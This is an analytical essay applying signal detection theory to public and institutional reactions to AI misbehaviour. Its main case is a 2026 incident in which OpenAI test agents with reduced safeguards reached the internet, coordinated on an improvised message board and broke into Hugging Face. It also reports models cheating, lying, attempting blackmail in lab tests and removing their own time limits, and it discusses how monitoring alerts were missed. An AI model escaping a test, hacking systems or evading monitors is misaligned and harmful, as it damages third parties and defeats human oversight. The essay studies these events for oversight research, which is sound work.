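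Steady overall concern can hide changes in how strongly people feel and why, though. Someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is frightened now would give Pew the same answer both times. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 percent, while overall concern hardly changed. Perhaps the people who became more pessimistic about jobs were already concerned about AI, or worry about jobs may have replaced other worries, possibly including AI misbehavior.

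Quinnipiac University found a clearer rise. In a poll released in March 2026, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). The share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete was 24 percent in May 2023, 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

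Gallup's (2026) annual survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Nearly four in ten now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The earlier improvement is the closest these polls come to showing a decline in concern. In a February YouGov (2026) poll, 58 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI, but the poll measured distrust at only one time.

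None of these questions measures the reaction to a particular incident, which would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Pew finished its latest interviews on June 28, about three weeks before the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) includes a survey from the month after that news, and reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. But a lot happened in those twenty months, and the break-in may have had little to do with the rise.

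### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an investigation by the research group METR, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. Some 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

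The companies' own accounts show that OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, both published on August 26, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | How people responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or grasp what it meant |
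| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was behind it |
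| July 19–21 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21 |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realized that the intruders were probably its own agents.

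The June 27 alert is the clearest case of a warning that people saw and did not act on. Two weeks before the break-in, responders correctly identified what had triggered this valid alarm but judged that it didn't call for an interruption. That was a miss, though its cause can't be determined from a single case. Like the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island, the alert may have been less informative because of its setting, since suspicious network activity is less remarkable during a test of hacking skills.

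In May, information did not reach the people who needed it, as after the near miss at Davis-Besse. In early July, staff responded quickly but treated the problem as a security breach to repair. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests before understanding why agents were cooperating. Both failures could have happened without alarm fatigue. To make a case for alarm fatigue, an investigator would need to know how many earlier alerts the on-call staff had handled, how many of those had needed no action, and whether staff responses had weakened as alerts accumulated.

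OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This makes the criterion for stopping a test much more lenient. It also means responders have to judge whether the alert is accurate. The alert on June 27 was not a false positive, because the agents were doing what the tool had flagged. If it had counted as severe, staff could not have let the test continue just because the activity seemed unimportant.

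The rule makes sense if a missed escape is much worse than an unnecessary pause. If it is 200 times as bad, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance of a real escape is more than about half a percent. But responders who have paused dozens of tests because of false alarms may start to label alerts as false positives too readily, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the system's ability to catch this kind of behavior. A fairer test would use kinds of misbehavior its designers had not seen and count how often the system raises false alarms.

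### Alarm and indifference after the disclosure

The day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called it "terrifying". OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that the breach deserved "an unprecedented response" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defenses.

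Other people reacted less strongly. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column from late July, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied. A writer on the blog Unpredictable Tokens recognized it as the clearest real-world example yet of a classic scenario in AI safety, but admitted that it didn't feel like a big deal. The writer already knew that AI systems sometimes cheat on tests and were getting better at hacking, so only the scale of the attack was surprising, and it had done essentially no harm. The post also says that expectations adjust so quickly that incidents that would have sounded frightening a few months earlier "barely raise an eyebrow".

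This is candid testimony about numbness, but it comes from one person who follows AI closely. The writer wonders whether such an incident was ever likely to alarm someone so familiar with the subject. People who read every report of misbehavior have heard far more alarms than the public, so they may be the first to stop reacting. The post also fails to distinguish surprise from concern. Someone who had thought a breach like this was 80 percent likely would not be very surprised by it, but she should have been worried beforehand, and the breach gives her no reason to worry less.

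*Will there be warning shots?* (2025) made an earlier complaint about indifference. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more advanced AI. It lists models that had cheated on coding problems, lied to their developers and tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory tests, and describes the world's response as "more or less, a collective shrug". It says this was partly because these things had happened in the least worrying way possible, in contrived scenarios and only some of the time.

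Yudkowsky and Soares describe a weak reaction to AI misbehavior, but to show a decline they would need an earlier period when similar incidents caused more alarm. They instead compare the reaction with what people around 2010 *expected* would happen if an AI system were ever seen lying or trying to escape. If people never reacted strongly to such incidents, they can't have become tired of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". That prediction proved wrong in July 2026, though their broader worry that people would respond too weakly is harder to test.

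Attention to the breach also revived when METR published its findings in late August. Within hours, a Platformer columnist was seeing "holy shit" messages. The Washington Examiner noted that earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents were involved, while METR found about 700. People seem to have reacted again because the incident was worse than they had thought. We would expect this from people who can still tell a serious incident from a minor one, although METR's report would probably have attracted some attention whatever it contained.

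### What the breach caused

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards partly to Astra's own capabilities, so not all of this was a reaction to the breach. The delay was fairly short, and Gray Swan's results from early December already cover a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

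The July breach is more loosely linked to the calls for a slowdown. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI models. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. In Millar's summary, Amodei argued that AI could outrun people's ability to control it, and that current systems are misaligned enough to do catastrophic damage but not yet capable enough. The July breach supports both points, but so do other events. Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. An Anthropic researcher resigned over safety on September 8, and two days later the company described how people had repeatedly got around its safeguards to misuse its models.

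Campaigners had also been working toward a slowdown for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI with a letter supporting a slowdown, and calls the letter a landmark in work that other groups had long been doing. The breach may have helped mainly by making it easier for executives to publicly support what others had already organized.

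The government's actions are even harder to trace to one event. On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in November 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and about two weeks after Amodei's essay, but the timing alone is weak evidence that either one led to it.

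There is a somewhat better case that the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas were a response to the Hugging Face breach. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had begun its investigation that summer and wanted documents about safety incidents, which would include the breach. But the agency subpoenaed Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and also asked about privacy policies, so the investigation evidently covered more than the breach.

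These events suggest that concern has not simply faded. After several years of reports about smaller incidents, a more serious one led a company to interrupt its own training and prosecutors to open an investigation. The reaction may still have been too small. Millar considers it a failure and argues that preoccupation with future catastrophes has distracted people from harms AI is already causing.

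A better test of whether reactions are weakening would compare similar incidents that became public at different times. For example, Google announced on September 18 that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. If the press covered that announcement much less than the attack on Hugging Face, and independent graders judged the incidents equally serious, fatigue would be a plausible reason.

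### Approving what agents do

People who work with AI agents resemble nurses more closely than newspaper readers do, because they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user's approval for each action. Users can also let it act without approval and interrupt when they see something they don't like.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

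The rise in interruptions fits a change of strategy better than a loss of attention, which would lead people to approve more and interrupt less. Instead of checking every step in advance, experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. The Dutch nurses who checked an infant's heart trace on a screen before deciding whether to go to the bedside did something similar.

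The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it first appears, because some of it follows almost automatically when users switch off approvals. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while a user who has switched approvals off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user refuses permission in 8 percent of turns and interrupts in another 5 percent, while an experienced user refuses in 2 percent and interrupts in another 9 percent. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but objects to fewer turns overall, 11 percent compared with 13 percent. Still, the interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying some attention, since someone who had stopped watching altogether would rarely interrupt.

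Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, and those who remain may give it harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that using agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. For example, they cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A programmer with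 those habits might often interrupt the agent over things that looked wrong on the surface and still miss the serious problems.

Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from users' own accounts and from other kinds of automation. They argue well for designing agents that are easier to supervise, for instance by adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their paper does not show that Claude Code's experienced users have become worse at noticing trouble, but Anthropic's figures don't rule it out.

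### The missing false-alarm rate

Suppose one turn in a hundred contains a harmful action, and an experienced user interrupts 9 percent of all turns. If she stops 90 percent of the harmful turns, she also interrupts about 8 percent of the harmless ones, and her d′ is about 2.7. If she interrupts at random, she stops only 9 percent of the harmful turns, and her d′ is zero. Anthropic's interruption rate would be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to determine which actions were harmful, including those nobody interrupted.

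Polls are further from providing a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, because most don't ask about individual incidents. If Pew's 52 percent fell to 40, people might have become harder to alarm, less able to recognize danger, or reassured by good experiences with AI. News coverage responds to particular incidents, but an archive of articles leaves out the reports that editors read and decided not to cover. Those decisions include correct rejections and possibly misses. The writer who felt little alarm about Hugging Face described a reaction to one serious incident, which doesn't show how the same person reacts to trivial ones.

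OpenAI's records come closest, since they include dated alerts and how staff responded to each. But investigators who work backward from a breach, like those who study industrial accidents, have little reason to count the alerts staff correctly dismissed or the tests they stopped unnecessarily.

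## Is falling alarm about AI a stricter criterion or lost sensitivity?

Calculating d′ for reactions to AI misbehavior requires specifying who is reacting, what they are reacting to, and what they should have done. An engineer, a regulator and a newspaper reader see different evidence about the same incident and can respond to it in different ways.

### Who is watching, and for what

| Observer | Signal | Response | Who later decides whether it was a signal |
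| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-call engineer at an AI company | Activity that should stop | Pausing a test | The company's investigators, from its logs |
| Reviewer of incident reports | An incident that needs a full investigation | Escalating it | The company, or outsiders it lets in |
| Legislator or regulator | A danger that existing rules don't cover | A hearing, a subpoena, a new rule | Auditors or courts, perhaps years later |
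| Member of the public | A reason to vote differently or use AI differently | Doing so | Nobody in particular |

For each observer, noise is every other report that reaches them, including accurate ones that require no action from them. The model fits the engineer best, because she makes many similar decisions and leaves a record of them. Nobody lists the public's decisions or judges whether they were correct, so a hit rate for the public has no clear meaning.

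Even for the engineer, it can be hard to tell a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for six days at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That excluded the most instructive miss, a June 27 alert that on-call staff saw and decided not to act on.

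### A hundred incidents a year

Suppose a company's reviewers see 100 incidents a year, and a panel later agrees that 10 of them were serious. In year one the reviewers escalate 8 of the serious incidents and 27 of the minor ones. In year two they escalate only 6 of the serious ones. The table gives two versions of year two.

| | Year one | Year two: stricter criterion | Year two: lost sensitivity |
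| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents escalated, of 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Minor incidents escalated, of 90 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| Total escalated | 35 | 15 | 33 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.53 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

If the reviewers have become stricter, total escalations fall by more than half, which would look to an observer as if the company had stopped caring. The total barely changes if they have lost sensitivity but kept the same cutoff. Because nine-tenths of the incidents are minor, a steep drop in visible alarm mostly reflects how people treat minor incidents and is weak evidence that they can no longer recognize serious ones.

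Inattention would produce a pattern between those of a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity. If reviewers left a quarter of the reports unread and judged the rest as before, they would escalate about 6 serious incidents and 20 minor ones, and their calculated d′ would be about 1.0.

These numbers are less decisive than they look because they rest on only ten serious incidents a year. Reviewers who still catch 80 percent of serious incidents in the long run will, by chance, catch six or fewer out of ten in about one year in eight. In the lost-sensitivity version, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −1.8 to +0.7. In the stricter-criterion version, it runs from −1.1 to +1.4, so reviewers who seem only to have become stricter might also have lost much of their sensitivity. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop in d′ from 1.37 to 0.78,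 the company would need about 90 serious incidents in each year.

The data on minor incidents are more informative, because a fall from 27 to 9 out of 90 is far too large to be chance. A year of records can therefore show that reviewers are flagging fewer minor incidents, while leaving open whether they are still good at finding serious ones.

### Stricter is not the same as right

Suppose the company establishes that its reviewers have become stricter without losing sensitivity. Each year they now miss two additional serious incidents and make 18 fewer unnecessary escalations. This is an improvement only if a miss is less than nine times as bad as an unnecessary escalation.

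Suppose a miss is six times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, so the stricter policy is better. Then the company releases more capable systems, and 20 of the next 100 incidents are serious. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the stricter policy now causes four extra misses and avoids 16 escalations, so it is better only if a miss is less than four times as bad. The reviewers' d′ and criterion haven't changed, but the criterion is now too strict. The same happens if the base rate stays the same and the stakes rise. If a miss becomes 20 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, the two extra misses outweigh the 18 escalations avoided by more than two to one.

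### The shepherd and his neighbors

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, uses the fable of the boy who cried wolf to argue for a lenient criterion. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, then stopping one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. She argues that a warning about something terrible is worth giving while the chance of it is still low, so people should expect that most good warnings will be about things that don't happen.

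A commenter replied that alarms also take effort from the shepherd's neighbors. The shepherd's loss if the wolf gets through may be 100 times the effort of answering an alarm, while a neighbor's is only 10 times. If one alarm in 20 is real, answering all 20 takes 20 units of effort, which is worthwhile for the shepherd, who saves 100, but not for a neighbor, who saves 10. The neighbors rationally stop coming, and nobody turns up for the twenty-first alarm even if there is a wolf.

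The reply works well for damage that falls mostly on one party. Other AI companies lost little when agents broke into Hugging Face, and they would have lost a lot by halting their own testing for months. The reply is weaker for the catastrophes that worry Grace most, since a disaster that killed everyone would harm the neighbors as much as the shepherd. People who stay home in that case must either think the wolf is less likely or be counting on somebody else to go.

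The shepherd could also use one call for a rustle in the bushes and another for a wolf in plain sight, so that neighbors who ignored the first could still come running for the second. With a single call for both, neighbors who sensibly stopped responding to rustles would also stop responding to wolves.

### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said while moderating a panel for the paper's *DealBook Summit* (2024) that people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

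Defenders answer that few advocates predicted those systems would end the world. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause nor that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, its concern was misinformation and similar misuse. One sympathetic writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and got none that fit. However, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared the writer's views.

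The defense is weaker where some advocates proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless. One 2023 plan set a threshold that Meta's openly released Llama 2 had already exceeded. Proposing a precaution isn't the same as predicting a disaster, but a listener who hears the proposal as "this is dangerous" will count it as a false alarm.

A warning that states a probability is also hard to score. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10 percent over roughly the next ten years. If he is right, there is a 90 percent chance that this won't happen. Someone who gives ten independent warnings of 5 percent each has a 60 percent chance of seeing none of them come true. Grace proposes scoring the whole record of a person or a movement. That is fair to the people giving the warnings, but it requires many warnings, and advocates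 who want credit for accuracy will have to include forecasts that could be proven wrong within a few years.

Other critics say the warnings are insincere. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, quotes Hubinger's figure as an example of "criti-hype", in which people in the industry advertise the power of their products by warning about them. If insiders would sound the alarm regardless of what they saw, their warnings would carry no information, and listeners would lose nothing by ignoring them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a milder criticism of Anthropic's chief executive. It says his policy proposals are so timid compared with the dangers he describes that people can easily dismiss his warnings as hype.

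One way to check whether a warning is insincere is to look at what the person giving it loses by doing so. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose fears Jones mocks, gave up his job. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about OpenAI, which would be very unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause training. Jones also lists loss of control among the dangers that have not come to pass. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked another company, which was a loss of control, though far less serious than extinction.

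### Nothing looks scary once an AI has done it

Alarm could also fade without anyone making an obvious mistake. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander (2024) recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators never wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done all of these, but each case was dull when examined closely.

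For example, an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese company Sakana removed the time limit on its own work. But its coding tool showed a language model error messages and asked for fixes, so when the program ran out of time, the model removed the limit. Alexander suspects that nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it, and adds, "I can't even say this is wrong." ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, fooled some of its users, but nobody should have concluded from this that machines could think. Still, if each case looks dull when examined, he finds it hard to say where a red line should go.

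In the model's terms, learning about the error message improves discrimination, because it separates the Sakana case from one in which a system worked to escape a limit it understood. An explanation that fits every case doesn't help with this. Platformer quotes a reader who dismissed the Hugging Face attack by arguing that a system's only intent comes from its prompt. That argument would apply equally to an agent that botched a spreadsheet and one that shut down a hospital, so people who rely on it can't tell the two apart, however strict or lenient their criterion is. "OpenAI had turned off the safeguards for this test" is a better reason for calm, because it is true of some incidents and false of others.

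One rough way to check for lost sensitivity without knowing the hit rate is to ask someone who dismisses an incident what would have to be different for them to take it seriously. A person who has only become stricter can answer, so being unable to answer suggests lost sensitivity.

Judging incidents one at a time also discards evidence. Suppose a single incident is only weak evidence about whether AI systems in general are becoming dangerous, with a d′ of 0.5. For independent incidents, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so nine together would give a d′ of 1.5. A reader who finds each one unconvincing and forgets it stays at 0.5. Incidents that involve the same few models aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

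*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, presents a gloomier version of Alexander's idea. The effect is named after a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others correctly dismiss it, and afterward nobody can easily raise it again, even when the technology has caught up. People would then have set the right criterion at first but never revised it as the base rate rose.

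The events of 2026 count against the strong form of both accounts. Earlier escapes from test environments had been small and easy to explain away, yet people who knew about them still reacted to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the mitigating factors, including the missing safeguards and a possibly botched test environment, and still calls it a misaligned AI going rogue. He has since come to think that most people ignore an obvious problem until it happens and then pay attention. These reactions look more like a strict criterion than an inability to recognize trouble, though they come from a few specialists responding to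 one very large signal.

### Where the model fits badly

The standard model assumes that the signal and noise curves stay fixed, but AI systems keep changing. If newer systems are better at hiding what they do, serious incidents will look more like minor ones, and a reader's d′ will fall even though her judgment hasn't worsened. Her d′ could also rise, since an attack by hundreds of agents is easier to recognize than an edited time limit.

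People also disagree about whether a mild first incident is evidence that later ones will be mild. Some took comfort from how little harm the Hugging Face attack did, but Alexander replies that a mild cough is no reason to think a cancer is mild. His comparison assumes that AI incidents get worse as cancer does, which is what he needs to show. Doctors know how cancer progresses because they have followed many patients, whereas nobody has followed even one AI system from its first escape to a catastrophe. His argument is stronger when he says that people already know how much damage hacking can do.

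Developers also choose much of what others see. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much detail as it did. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that the incident came to light partly because Hugging Face went public, and that OpenAI then probably felt forced to disclose its part. Google took about four months to announce that its models had hacked three companies.

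A change in reporting can look like a change in concern. Suppose a developer publishes reports of 10 serious incidents and 30 minor ones in one year, covering all the serious ones. The next year, it again publishes all 10 serious incidents, but better testing raises the number of minor ones to 90. A reader who takes 80 percent of serious reports and 30 percent of minor ones seriously will go from reacting to 17 of 40 reports to 35 of 100. The share falls from 43 to 35 percent, even though she judges reports the same way. Fixed reporting rules would help prevent this. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm, which would include near misses that a company might prefer to leave out.

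In the model, each observer decides alone, but people take cues from one another. If ten officials each have an 80 percent chance of acting on a serious report and decide independently, at least one will almost certainly act. If nine of them instead wait and copy the first, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody acts, even though the officials are equally good judges in both cases.

Such cues may explain more than fatigue does. Fortune (2026) discusses why Coxon's resignation in September 2026 went viral when earlier departures had not. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, AI mostly astonished people, and there was no public backlash for his warning to build on. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, public opposition to data centers had barely begun, and much of the public had seen Altman's firing and reinstatement as an internal company matter. By 2026, data centers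 had become a political issue and other people were already worried. On this account, similar warnings drew more response as they accumulated, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Coxon's warning also came after the Hugging Face attack, so the evidence had changed as well as the public mood.

Finally, there may be no agreed truth against which to score people's judgments about whether alarm is warranted. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that headlines about rogue machines misrepresented the incident, and that basic engineering practices would have prevented the breach. Kate Klonick, writing in Lawfare, accepts that something real happened but thinks OpenAI turned it to its advantage. Buck Shlegeris, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, warned people worried about AI not to claim too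 much, because OpenAI may never have given some of the models any alignment training. These critics disagree with Cotra about what the incident showed. But Khlaaf clearly thinks OpenAI should have acted differently, so a panel could agree that the breach called for a response even if its members disagreed about why.

A panel would disagree more about less dramatic incidents, and small disagreements matter when there are only ten serious cases. In the lost-sensitivity version of year two, the reviewers missed four serious incidents. If the panel decides that two of those were minor after all, d′ rises from 0.78 to 1.22, and most of the apparent loss disappears.

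The panel may also lack the facts it needs. *If Anyone Builds It* criticizes AI companies for training bad behavior away without finding out what went wrong, which would leave nobody able to tell whether a minor incident was an early sign of something worse. OpenAI did better after the breach. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigators found cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools. This finding gives a panel some reason to treat similar small incidents as serious, though it came too late for anyone who had to judge them at the time.

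### What the model can still be used for

We cannot yet tell whether the public has lost the ability to recognize serious AI misbehavior or has merely become more discerning, because either claim requires the public's false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured. Signal detection theory can already be applied inside a company where staff handle many logged alerts, provided that somebody also investigates a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

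Researchers could use the laboratory's method to test other readers. They could collect 40 past reports, half of which a panel had judged serious, remove the names and dates, and ask several hundred people which ones call for action. They would repeat this each year with the same reports and a fresh sample of people, to hold the incidents constant. If d′ stayed level while c rose, people would have become stricter. If d′ stayed level on the old reports but was lower on new ones, the incidents would have become harder to judge. The old reports would need some rewriting, because a chatbot's clumsy lie from 2024 might look trivial to anyone who has since read of 700 agents attacking a company.
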